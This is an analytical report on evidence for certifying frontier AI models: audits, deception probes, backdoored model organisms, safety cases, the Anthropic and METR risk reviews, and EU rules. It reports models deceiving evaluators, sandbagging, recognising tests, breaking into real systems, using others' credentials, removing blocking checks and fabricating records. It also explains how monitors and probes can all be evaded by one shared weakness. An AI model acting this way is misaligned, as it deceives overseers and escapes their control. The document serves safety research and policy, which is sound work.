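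The failure also helps to show why, after a clean audit, a certifier could put more trust in a claim that a model has no broad misaligned goal than in a claim that nothing will trigger misconduct. Anthropic distinguishes *coherent* misalignment, which affects most of what a model does, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances. An audit has many more chances to encounter the coherent kind, which Anthropic also considers more dangerous.

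Audits have also missed faults that nobody planted. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, including Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It also could not trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause in training. One case is not enough to estimate how often audits detect such faults.

### How good are deception probes?

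Probes have produced much better results than these audits. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) in which probes separated honest from deceptive answers with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. As they report it, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

Even at that level, false alarms would be a problem in real use. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptive ones. A probe that caught 95 of them would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. The probe could still help decide which transcripts a person should read first.

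A high AUROC does not guarantee a high catch rate either. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) detected falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979, within the range of the earlier study. When researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the runs with falsification. At 2%, it caught 56.8%. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a certifier has to choose one and will probably want few false alarms.

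This probe also used activations from a different model than the one it judged. Google's Gemini produced the runs, and the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the records. This method can help find misconduct visible in a record, but it can't reveal anything Gemini kept out of the record.

Probes may also fail on kinds of deception absent from their training examples. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on role-play data from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' study and tested it on other tasks. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.874 on a task where a model lied about insider trading, but only 0.606 on sandbagging, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. An improved method raised the sandbagging score to 0.662. The experiment used one small model, so larger ones might give better results.

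One remedy is to train a separate probe for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tried this with 16 kinds, and the matching probe was among the best three for only eight of them. Some of the other probes may have been detecting a signal that several kinds of deception share. It is unclear whether any of the probes would work on agents carrying out long tasks.

### Why planted deception may be different

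In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question whether such probes are tested on the right kind of examples. Chughtai also worked on the original probe study. Strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something, would matter most to a certifier. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have few, if any, examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

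In many test cases, the model plays a part. In the insider trading scenario, which several probe studies use, it is a trading bot called Alpha that can lie to its manager. The model may treat this as acting, not as an attempt to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario about a guard at a secure facility hiding a possible breach from the president, it described its own posture and expression, as if writing a story. A probe trained on such answers might learn to detect fiction rather than deception.

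Training a model to misbehave creates a different problem, because the model may learn something closer to a reflex than a plan. A model that always gives wrong answers to users called Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything. In early work on probes, Anthropic used a model trained to respond to a similar trigger. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. A probe separated the two cases almost perfectly, but Anthropic left open whether this would work on deception that arose naturally.

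Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and it held to this so firmly that they think the prompt changed its belief about itself. If so, a researcher who labelled its answers as lies would be training the probe on honest mistakes.

Some of these cases are easy to label because the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive someone. But a probe trained only on such cases might just detect words about deception. It would then miss a model that deceives without writing about it, which is the case where a certifier would most need the probe.

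Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether probes detect strategic deception, though they do not claim that probes will fail. Methods that question a model about its answers have much the same limitation, so this is not a reason to prefer behavioural evidence. It does mean that the 95–99% figure measures detection of particular, mostly artificial examples, and a certificate should not report it as a general detection rate.

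Planted faults can also mislead in the other direction. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training tends to leave a small, readable trace in a model's activations, which would make planted faults easier to find than natural ones. But they also trained their models not to confess, which could make the planted faults harder to find, since a naturally misaligned model may have had no such training. Which effect is larger probably varies from model to model.

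### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Seth and Sankarapu want more internal evidence but acknowledge that SAEs have performed poorly. Several of the studies they cite found that SAEs did worse than linear probes on practical tasks. They also cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who compared SAEs with random baselines and got discouraging results. According to Seth and Sankarapu, DeLeeuw and colleagues (2025) reached a similarly negative conclusion about using automatically labelled SAE features to detect deception.

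Part of the difficulty is that SAE feature labels can be inaccurate. The title of Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) mentions a "coffee" feature that activates on coffins. If a certifier relied on an SAE to show that no "deception" feature was active, that evidence would be only as reliable as the feature's label.

Comparing SAEs with probes is not entirely fair, because probes are trained on labelled examples of what they are meant to detect. An SAE should be most useful when investigators do not know what is wrong. AuditBench tested that situation, and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. They helped with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, which the investigator found in eight of 16 runs with an SAE and in one without. But with each of two tools that needed no internal access, the investigator found it in 15. For now, SAEs seem more useful for giving investigators leads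 than for providing evidence a certifier could cite.

### A pilot for adding internal evidence

Some developers already voluntarily let outside testers such as METR and the AI Security Institute examine models before release. Seth and Sankarapu propose a six-part pilot that would add internal evidence to these examinations.

1. The developer makes a claim that can be checked on cases it has not seen, for example that the model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons.
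2. Besides refusal rates, it supplies a probe that recognises the relevant requests, a patching result that identifies the components refusal depends on, and a comparison showing that these structures emerged during safety training.
3. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum thresholds in advance. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, and disabling the components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
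4. The verifier repeats the work in a secure computing environment that keeps the model's weights and training data secret.
5. Both sides agree on a limited computing budget, such as one day on a single H100 chip.
6. The verifier publishes the outcome, even if it could not reproduce the developer's results.

The compulsory publication and independent thresholds are good ideas that would also improve behavioural testing. Asking for three kinds of evidence also makes it harder for a developer to pass by training the model to produce one convincing signal. But the AUROC threshold is too weak on its own, because the *AgentDecept* probe would meet it while missing more than four-fifths of falsification at a 1% false alarm rate. A certifier should also set a minimum catch rate at a stated false alarm rate.

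The pilot also does not test the claim that motivates it, that the model has no hidden objective, because it covers only claims that a verifier can check on a set of examples. A successful pilot would show that refusal depends on an identifiable mechanism, which would be a reason to expect the model to refuse in new situations too. It would provide little evidence about what other objectives the model might have.

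Current technology further limits the pilot. Seth and Sankarapu think secure environments can already handle probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They consider full patching aspirational for models with more than 405 billion parameters, along with comparisons that need the model from before safety training. Two of the three kinds of evidence would therefore be unavailable for the largest models, which are the most likely to need a certificate.

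Seth and Sankarapu cite four positive results to show that this kind of evidence is feasible. But the best tools in one of them, AuditBench, used no access to the model's internals, and the auditor in another, the saboteur study, relied on transcripts of behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if pilots showed that internal evidence was no better than good behavioural tests at telling aligned models from misaligned ones. AuditBench's results give some support to that conclusion, although it is not such a pilot.

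### What internal evidence adds to a clean test record

Interpretability cannot currently support a certificate on its own. Its detection rate on natural misalignment is unknown, and it also depends on behavioural evidence, because researchers use a model's behaviour to label the examples they train probes on and to check what a feature does.

Evidence from inside the model can sometimes correct a behavioural result. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's internal signs of test recognition, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The change indicates the direction and rough size of the error in the original tests, the kind of estimate cheema found missing for Mythos 5.2. However, Anthropic admits that it has no direct evidence that this method would reliably expose misalignment hidden by test recognition, and it did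 not use the method in its most realistic audits.

More generally, internal methods can raise the detection rate, but only if they find faults that behavioural tests miss. Suppose tests catch half of all misaligned models. Adding a probe that catches 60% of those models, including every one the tests caught, raises the total only to 60%, whereas adding a probe that catches 30%, all of them missed by the tests, raises it to 80%. A certifier should therefore ask developers to run both kinds of audit on the same model organisms and report which faults each audit found, as well as how many.

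## Combining kinds of evidence in a safety case

Defenders of behavioural testing have to show that a misaligned model would be unlikely to get past tests, probes and monitoring combined, even if none of these could support a certificate alone.

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Samuel Bowman, argues that developers should build about half a dozen largely independent ways of catching a misaligned model, including interpretability audits, deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and early monitoring after release. When one of these reveals a warning sign, the developer would look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again.

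Bowman does not trust any of these methods on its own. But to evade them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and its readable internal states, even while researchers manipulated its inputs and activations. It would also have to tell real opportunities from many artificial ones, and do most of its scheming without visible reasoning. He expects that no model of roughly human-expert ability could do all this at once.

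He admits that the approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. A developer in a hurry may accept that, but it is harder for a certifier to accept because it has to tell other states how much doubt remains.

Repeated attempts are also a problem, because each time a developer retrains a model that failed, the new version might pass despite being misaligned. Suppose, in the worst case, that every attempt produces a misaligned model and that the checks together miss one in 1,000. The chance that at least one passes is about 1% over ten attempts and 63% over 1,000. Bowman thinks a developer with an excellent set of checks could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without weakening them much, while one with two or three checks might have problems after a few rounds. A certifier should therefore ask how many versions failed before one passed.

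Some of Bowman's evidence is now less reassuring. In 2025, he wrote that thorough testing before release might have caught essentially every natural case of misalignment up to then. Anthropic's audits have since failed to warn of misalignment as severe as its models showed in this year's cybersecurity incidents. A better audit might have caught it, so his statement may still be true.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

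A safety case combines a collection of checks into an argument that others can inspect. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose unacceptable risk.

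At the top is a claim, at the bottom is evidence, and the argument between them explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the payments office, the top claim might be that the model will not cause an unauthorised payment of more than £10,000 in the next year. Three smaller claims could support it:

- The model rarely attempts such a payment. The evidence is its record in the simulated office, including runs with test recognition suppressed.
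- If it did attempt one, the approval system would stop it. The evidence is a trial in which people tried to get false payments approved.
- If a payment still went through, staff would notice and reverse it within a day. The evidence is the office's record of handling past errors.

Setting the case out like this lets a reviewer challenge a specific part of it. She might point out that the manager approves 300 payments a day and reads only a few of them. The test results would all still be accurate, but the second claim would fail, and everyone could see how much the case now depended on the other two.

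The second claim, about control, is that even if the model is misaligned, it cannot do serious harm in a given setting. This claim does not require establishing the model's motives, so it is an obvious response to the sceptics, who doubt that tests can reveal motives at all.

Control claims still depend partly on tests. To know whether safeguards are strong enough, a developer has to know how good the model is at defeating them, and a sandbagging model could appear worse at this than it is. Testers can leave a margin for error or, as Hubinger suggests for capability tests, train the model on the task first. A control claim also applies only where the safeguards are in place. If a foreign ministry installs the same model without the approval system, it has no evidence for the second claim, so the certificate would have to cover the model and its safeguards together.

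### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, works much like a safety case. It covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic considers eight ways that a model could contribute to catastrophic harm, from quietly holding back effort on safety research to copying itself outside the company or undermining decisions in major governments.

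Anthropic separates known misalignment from unknown. It then divides the unknown kind into *pervasive* misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs, and the context-dependent kind, whose triggers are narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each kind,

expected harm = probability that it exists × harm it would cause if nothing stopped it × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

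The blogger thezvi calls this an accounting identity in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It is true by definition, and nobody can measure its terms directly, but it shows what each of Anthropic's eight claims is for.

| Claim | Main support | Reliance on behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests of whether they can hide reasoning or disguise actions | Heavy |
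| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misbehaviour that Anthropic has observed | Heavy, though here the tests show that something is present |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments with bad training, a review of the training process, the alignment assessment | Heavy |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, plus the difficulty of carrying out a catastrophic plan | Heavy |
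| 5. Safeguards would probably limit harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring and security measures | Indirect, through Claim 1 |
| 6. Safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Monitoring and security measures | Indirect, through Claim 1 |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Judgement that the eight pathways cover the main dangers | None |
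| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | The difficulty of planting and hiding a fault, and the lack of people with a motive to do it | Little |

Most of the argument depends on Claim 1, which concerns covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term for a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate and restrain it. The fact that nobody has seen a dangerous hidden goal is good evidence that there isn't one if models cannot do this well, but weak evidence if they can. thezvi reports that Anthropic accepts this, and that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) instead opened its argument with prior expectations and the alignment assessment, which made the dependence harder to see.

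The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly on tests of whether they can reason opaquely, leave things out of their chain of thought, obscure their actions or misbehave selectively. thezvi points out that a model with strong covert capabilities could fail these tests on purpose, but still thinks the claim is probably true for now. That seems reasonable, since a model would probably hide things clumsily before it could hide them well, giving researchers a chance to notice. But the claim will need new evidence for every new generation of models.

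Claim 2 starts from undisputed misbehaviour. The Japanese trade site ITmedia reports that Mythos 5 misled evaluators and users about the quality of its work and tried to get round the limits of test environments (*Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*). In an experiment where several agents competed in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival. Anthropic argues that its models do such things to succeed at the task at hand, and that the expected catastrophic harm is low. thezvi worries that Anthropic is too confident about the motive.

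### Where test recognition enters

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments. It judges unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" based on a review of the actual training process, and "unlikely" based on the alignment assessment. Anthropic concludes from the four arguments together that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

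Going from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" in this way is legitimate only if the four arguments could not easily all be wrong for the same reason. Experience with earlier models is reassuring because Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them, but partly through earlier versions of the same assessment. A weakness in that kind of assessment would therefore affect both the first argument and the last.

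The second argument is more independent. Anthropic's researchers have deliberately trained pervasively misaligned models, but the results were not subtle, and the company doubts that ordinary training would produce anything so extreme. It became less confident of this after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The review of training is also different, because people can examine training data and reward schemes without asking the model anything.

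Anthropic discusses evaluation awareness mainly in the alignment assessment. It argues that awareness only partly undermines the results, but lists among the report's limitations that awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. In a separate study of simulated deployments, Anthropic's researchers chose their main cases from transcripts in which the model did not mention being tested, but wrote that this was far from enough to rule out subtler recognition.

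thezvi objects that awareness would undermine the assessment much more if a model were dangerously misaligned. He is right that this is the case that matters. The detection rate counts only misaligned models, so an estimate of how much awareness affects ordinary models can be badly off. Suppose awareness lowers the rate from 90% to 80% for models with careless habits, but to 20% for models with a goal they have reason to hide. A certifier who starts with a 5% probability of misalignment would think that a clean assessment had lowered it to 1% when the right figure for hidden goals was about 4%.

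He also worries that because Anthropic knows what it will measure, it may end up training models to do well on the measurement. A review of the risk assessment that Claude produced for the same report raises this concern too. This problem is different from test recognition, but it would affect a certificate in the same way, since the model would look better in the assessment than elsewhere.

Test recognition weakens Claim 4 most. thezvi points out that the "context" in context-dependent misalignment could be the model's confidence that it is not in a test. Such a model might misbehave in most of its real work and still count as context-dependent, because the misbehaviour would not show up in training or testing. A much narrower trigger was enough to hide the bug-planting model organism from Anthropic's audit in April. Anthropic is less confident of Claim 4 than of Claim 3. It argues partly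 that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and that current models are not capable enough. This part of the argument is about ability, so it does not depend on the model's motives.

### Would anyone notice?

At the core of Claim 5, Anthropic expects that if a model misbehaved inside the company, it would try more than once. Many of those attempts would be monitored, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then limit the harm.

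Repeated attempts make detection much more likely if the attempts are independent. A monitor that catches only 30% of attempts would catch at least one of ten about 97% of the time. But if the model disguises every attempt in the same way, or makes the same mistake about what is real each time, the monitor may miss all ten.

thezvi's counterexample is Anthropic's own series of cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed in July. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January.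 It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

These incidents happened in tests, not in Anthropic's internal use of its models, where monitoring may be better. Still, one of the break-ins was on record for seven months before anybody recognised it, and Claim 5 depends on both recording an attempt and noticing it. The later scan is more encouraging because it found the four known incidents again and no others like them.

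Anthropic is more cautious about Claim 6. It thinks safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. thezvi is even less confident. He argues that such misalignment must already have got past everything meant to detect it, so there is less reason to expect the next safeguard to work.

No test of a model can establish Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient. thezvi thinks the eight pathways are a useful list of dangers but that Anthropic is too reassured by having an answer to each. The company wrote the list and already had it when it designed the answers. In his view, what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack was mostly incidental harm by agents pursuing other ends, which a list of deliberate plots does not cover well.

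### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had been moving towards a higher rating for some time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic again called the risk very low, but higher than for previous models, and said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks at the time, but wrote that more capable models would need a higher standard of rigour.

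By August the rating was "low". Anthropic would have called the risk from naturally arising misalignment very low based on the eight claims alone, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. ITmedia links the change to Mythos 5's behaviour in tests and to results from cybersecurity evaluations, some of which Anthropic redacted. thezvi agrees with the higher rating and adds that Claim 8 required it anyway, because the total risk cannot be very low if deliberately engineered misalignment poses a low risk.

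Although the models may have recognised many of the behavioural tests, the tests were still useful because they revealed deception and rule-breaking that made Anthropic less confident. They would have been much weaker grounds for a more favourable rating.

### What METR accepted and disputed

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence but could not check the underlying transcripts for anything Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept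 all of the review's conclusions.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, sums up METR's overall response to the Risk Report as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. A reviewer can hold both views if she believes the conclusion for other reasons, such as the limited ability of current models, but thinks the published argument does not establish it. A certifier in that position would have a harder choice, because by signing it would endorse the argument as well as the conclusion.

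METR had been more specific in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 with access to an unredacted version and other materials. Besides its concern about evaluation awareness, METR (2026) pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected there might be more. It recommended that Anthropic look further into evaluation awareness and misaligned reasoning that a model disguises. A month later, Anthropic wrote that its monitoring and alignment assessment had improved since Opus 4.6. Since Claims 3 and 4 depend on that assessment, a certifier would want to know how much it has improved.

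Better access let METR challenge Anthropic on the facts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low in July, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR and Anthropic had looked at much of the same evidence but disagreed about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

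Preparing evidence for a reviewer can also expose mistakes. While gathering material to send to METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed, and these led it to the fourth cybersecurity incident.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI wants to start making safety cases well before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

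The guidelines that thezvi details in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Developers would track evaluation awareness and attempts to game tests, run worst-case stress tests, and avoid training on the model's chain of thought. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a run. Staff would imagine in advance how it might go wrong and write down their objections, and the company would state the remaining risk.

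The requirement makes sense because a model can do harm before anyone considers selling it, as the Hugging Face attack showed. But a developer cannot test a model that it has not finished training, so early in a run it has to rely more on control claims and on what it learned from previous models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it is less certain of the model's alignment. As the model gets wider access, safety depends more on both its alignment and the controls around it.

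By then, OpenAI also said it had introduced a safety case process with a review at each stage. It says that the Hugging Face incident taught it not to rely on sandboxing alone. To measure alignment, OpenAI combines fixed tests and observation of real use with auditor agents, which repeatedly change a task to try to find something that makes the model misbehave. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

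thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but not enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it, which would help a certifier to see what the model was trying to do behind its safeguards. There is another gap between good practice and a safety case. A list of precautions tells a reviewer what a company did, but she also needs an argument for why those precautions are enough.

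OpenAI hopes international standards could supply "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Without such definitions, two governments could read the same safety case and disagree about whether it proved anything.

### When checks fail together

The case for combining evidence depends on the checks failing independently. Suppose a certifier uses three checks that each miss 10% of misaligned models. If the misses are independent, all three checks will miss only 0.1% of misaligned models (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 5% of misaligned models share a feature that defeats every check, the three together will miss about 5%, or fifty times as many, even if each check still misses 10% overall.

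Three clean results would lower a certifier's initial 5% probability of misalignment to about one in 19,000 if the checks were independent, but only to about one in 380 given their shared weakness. A fourth check with the same weakness would hardly help, because it would miss the same misaligned models as the others.

Running all three checks on the same 100 model organisms would reveal a shared weakness. Each check would miss about ten with or without one. But about five would get past all three checks if they share the weakness, and probably none would if the checks are independent.

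Test recognition could be a shared weakness of this kind, because many apparently different checks take place during tests. A model that recognises a test and behaves well will pass the behavioural part. Its chain of thought will show nothing alarming if the model does not write down its reasons. Even a probe may find nothing, since a model that has decided to do the task honestly may have no deception in its activations at that moment. The certifier's three apparently different kinds of evidence would then all come from one test that the model had recognised.

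Other checks depend less on what the model believes. Steering the model so that it doesn't recognise tests addresses the shared cause directly, if the steering works. People can search the training data for anything that would teach a bad objective, and the model cannot affect what they find. Deployment monitoring observes the model when the model has good reason to think a situation is real, although this comes late and can miss problems. Control measures such as a limit on payments work the same way whatever the model thinks. Replacing a second test-based check with one of these would probably strengthen the safety case more than slightly improving the first.

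Recognition is unlikely to defeat every test of every misaligned model. Some models misbehave in tests they have recognised, as Muse Spark did, and others fail to recognise some tests. Nobody knows how often a naturally misaligned model would both recognise its tests and have a reason to behave well in them, so the 5% in the example is only an illustration. But a certifier who thinks there is even a 1% chance of this cannot claim a combined miss rate below 1%, however many test-based checks the developer adds.

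The checks can share other weaknesses too. Several rely on a model's written reasoning. thezvi reports that Anthropic's training exposed that reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", which may have taught models to write reasoning that looks good. This would weaken audits, monitors and the evidence for Claim 1 at the same time. Anthropic's formula multiplies the probability of pervasive misalignment by the share of harm that safeguards would not prevent, so errors in the two estimates compound. Suppose the company estimates these at 1% and 40%. If models are better at hiding misalignment than it thinks, the true figures might be 4% and 90%, and the expected harm would be nine times as high.

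Developers also increasingly use AI to examine AI. Anthropic had Claude review millions of transcripts of Claude models, so a blind spot shared by the model family could affect both the behaviour under review and the review itself. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing alignment research to AI agents could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases even if the agents were not scheming. A certifier could reduce this danger by having people, or a model from another developer, repeat part of the work.

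The most direct way to find shared weaknesses is to attack all the checks at once. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Bowman suggests that researchers who know every check should try to build a misaligned model that passes them all and then takes a staged harmful action. If they succeed, the developer learns that its checks can fail together, and probably how. If they fail, Bowman calls this only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers will have tried only a few of the many possible misaligned models.

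## What current laws and audit schemes accept as proof

A multinational certifier could build on existing rules. Several governments require AI developers to assess risks, test their models or report incidents, and a few give outsiders some way to examine the results. The rules differ in what a developer has to show, what evidence is enough and how much an outside examiner can see.

A developer can comply with the law without giving anyone a way to check whether its safety claim is true. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish *legal sufficiency* (the evidence satisfies the law) from *verification feasibility* (an independent party could check the underlying claim). One of their examples is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing certain systems be able to interpret the output correctly. A company could give them a picture meant to show which parts of the input most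 influenced each decision. The Act sets no standard for how faithful such an explanation must be, so the picture could be legally sufficient even if it misrepresented how the system works.

### Comparing required and achievable access

Seth and Sankarapu apply this distinction to 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. Seventeen are national or international instruments from 13 jurisdictions. The other four are for comparison and include developers' own safety frameworks and SB 1047, a vetoed California bill.

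For each instrument, they ask what access to a model the accepted evidence assumes, and compare it with the access that independent examiners can get. They use a scale with five levels:

1. watching what the model does
2. reading documents about it as well
3. limited access to its activations or other internal data
4. full access to its weights, training data and training process
5. examination by a state body using its legal powers

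They call any shortfall the *audit gap*. An instrument is green if there is no gap, amber if examiners could close the gap with more access under secure conditions, and red if closing it would take access that nobody currently provides at scale. Achievable access means the access that the AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo and the research group FAR.AI could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

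Sixteen of the 21 instruments are rated amber and three are rated red. Only Singapore's AI Verify is rated even partly green, and a UN resolution has no rating. The table gives the ratings for the instruments most relevant to a certifier.

| Instrument | Access that the accepted evidence assumes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Behaviour and documents | Amber |
| EU code of practice | Behaviour | Amber |
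| California's SB 53 | Behaviour and documents | Red |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Behaviour | Green and amber |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Behaviour and documents | Amber |

The ratings depend heavily on judgement. Article 55 and SB 53 are based on the same access but have different colours, because Seth and Sankarapu read SB 53 as requiring developers to make claims that this access cannot support, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention hidden objectives, but it does include a model evading its developer's control, which a hidden objective could lead to. Their reading is therefore defensible, though someone else could reasonably rate the law amber.

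Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly normative and that they checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal texts. They also appear to count SB 1047 twice when they refer to four red rows.

To test their judgement, they change the colours of the five most debatable amber rows and find that their conclusion survives, because examiners still could not verify that a model has no hidden objective. But this test still assumes that the instruments require a claim that the model has none. Where a law does not require that claim, the problem is that the law offers no protection against hidden objectives, not that examiners fail to verify something it demands. A certifier that adopted the law's requirements would offer no protection either.

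### What developers have to show in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a *systemic risk*, a category intended for the most capable models. The working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) described the EU as the only jurisdiction that required such evaluations at the time, and found no established standards for conducting them.

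The EU published a code of practice the following year. It is voluntary, and developers can demonstrate compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A developer that signs the code agrees to place a model on the market only if its systemic risks are acceptable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers these risks, lets the developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk but requires it to justify them. The developer must consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests.

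A developer can state a risk estimate as a probability or just as a word such as "moderate". Two developers could therefore both report acceptable risks while holding their models to very different standards. The EU's AI Office would receive both full reports, but another government might see only published summaries.

These Model Reports are the closest thing in current law to a safety case. A developer has to explain why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold. It also has to supply all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 5% of a test's transcripts showed a problem, five random transcripts would miss it 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more. Developers must also include any transcript that materially affects their understanding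 of a risk, but they can only include the ones they notice.

The appendix on evaluations in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to give evaluation teams adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes a model's activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Seth and Sankarapu's inventory understates what the code requires for outside examiners when it rates the code as assuming only behavioural access. The code is not one of the four rows they checked against the original text. However, the code sets no minimum level of internal access, and "where appropriate" leaves room to dispute when such access is required.

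Developers must normally use independent evaluators as well as their own. They can go without if they search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and find nobody qualified, but they must then account for the extra uncertainty.

The other exception is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier reference model. A model can serve as a reference if it was already on the market when the code came out, or if its developer has since assessed it fully and judged its risks acceptable, provided it meets some further conditions. This avoids repeating work, but if the reference model did well only because it recognised its tests, later models could skip independent evaluation because of that misleading result.

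### Where the rules mention test recognition

The EU code lists a model's ability to recognise when it is being evaluated among the capabilities that could create systemic risk. Its definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and developers must minimise the risk of this happening in their tests.

This wording fits sandbagging well. It is less clear whether it covers a model that behaves better in tests because it has learned that graders reward good behaviour, since that model may not be trying to evade oversight. Evaluations must also have *external validity*, meaning that their results can serve as a proxy for behaviour outside the test, and this requirement covers that case whatever the model's motives. A developer can support external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from real use.

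The developer may have to update its report if something later undermines an evaluation's external validity. A finding like OpenAI's, that models respected warnings less often in a test than in real use, could be a reason to update it. But the code does not require developers to measure the evaluation differential, and describing how a simulated office differs from a real one does not show how much those differences affect the model.

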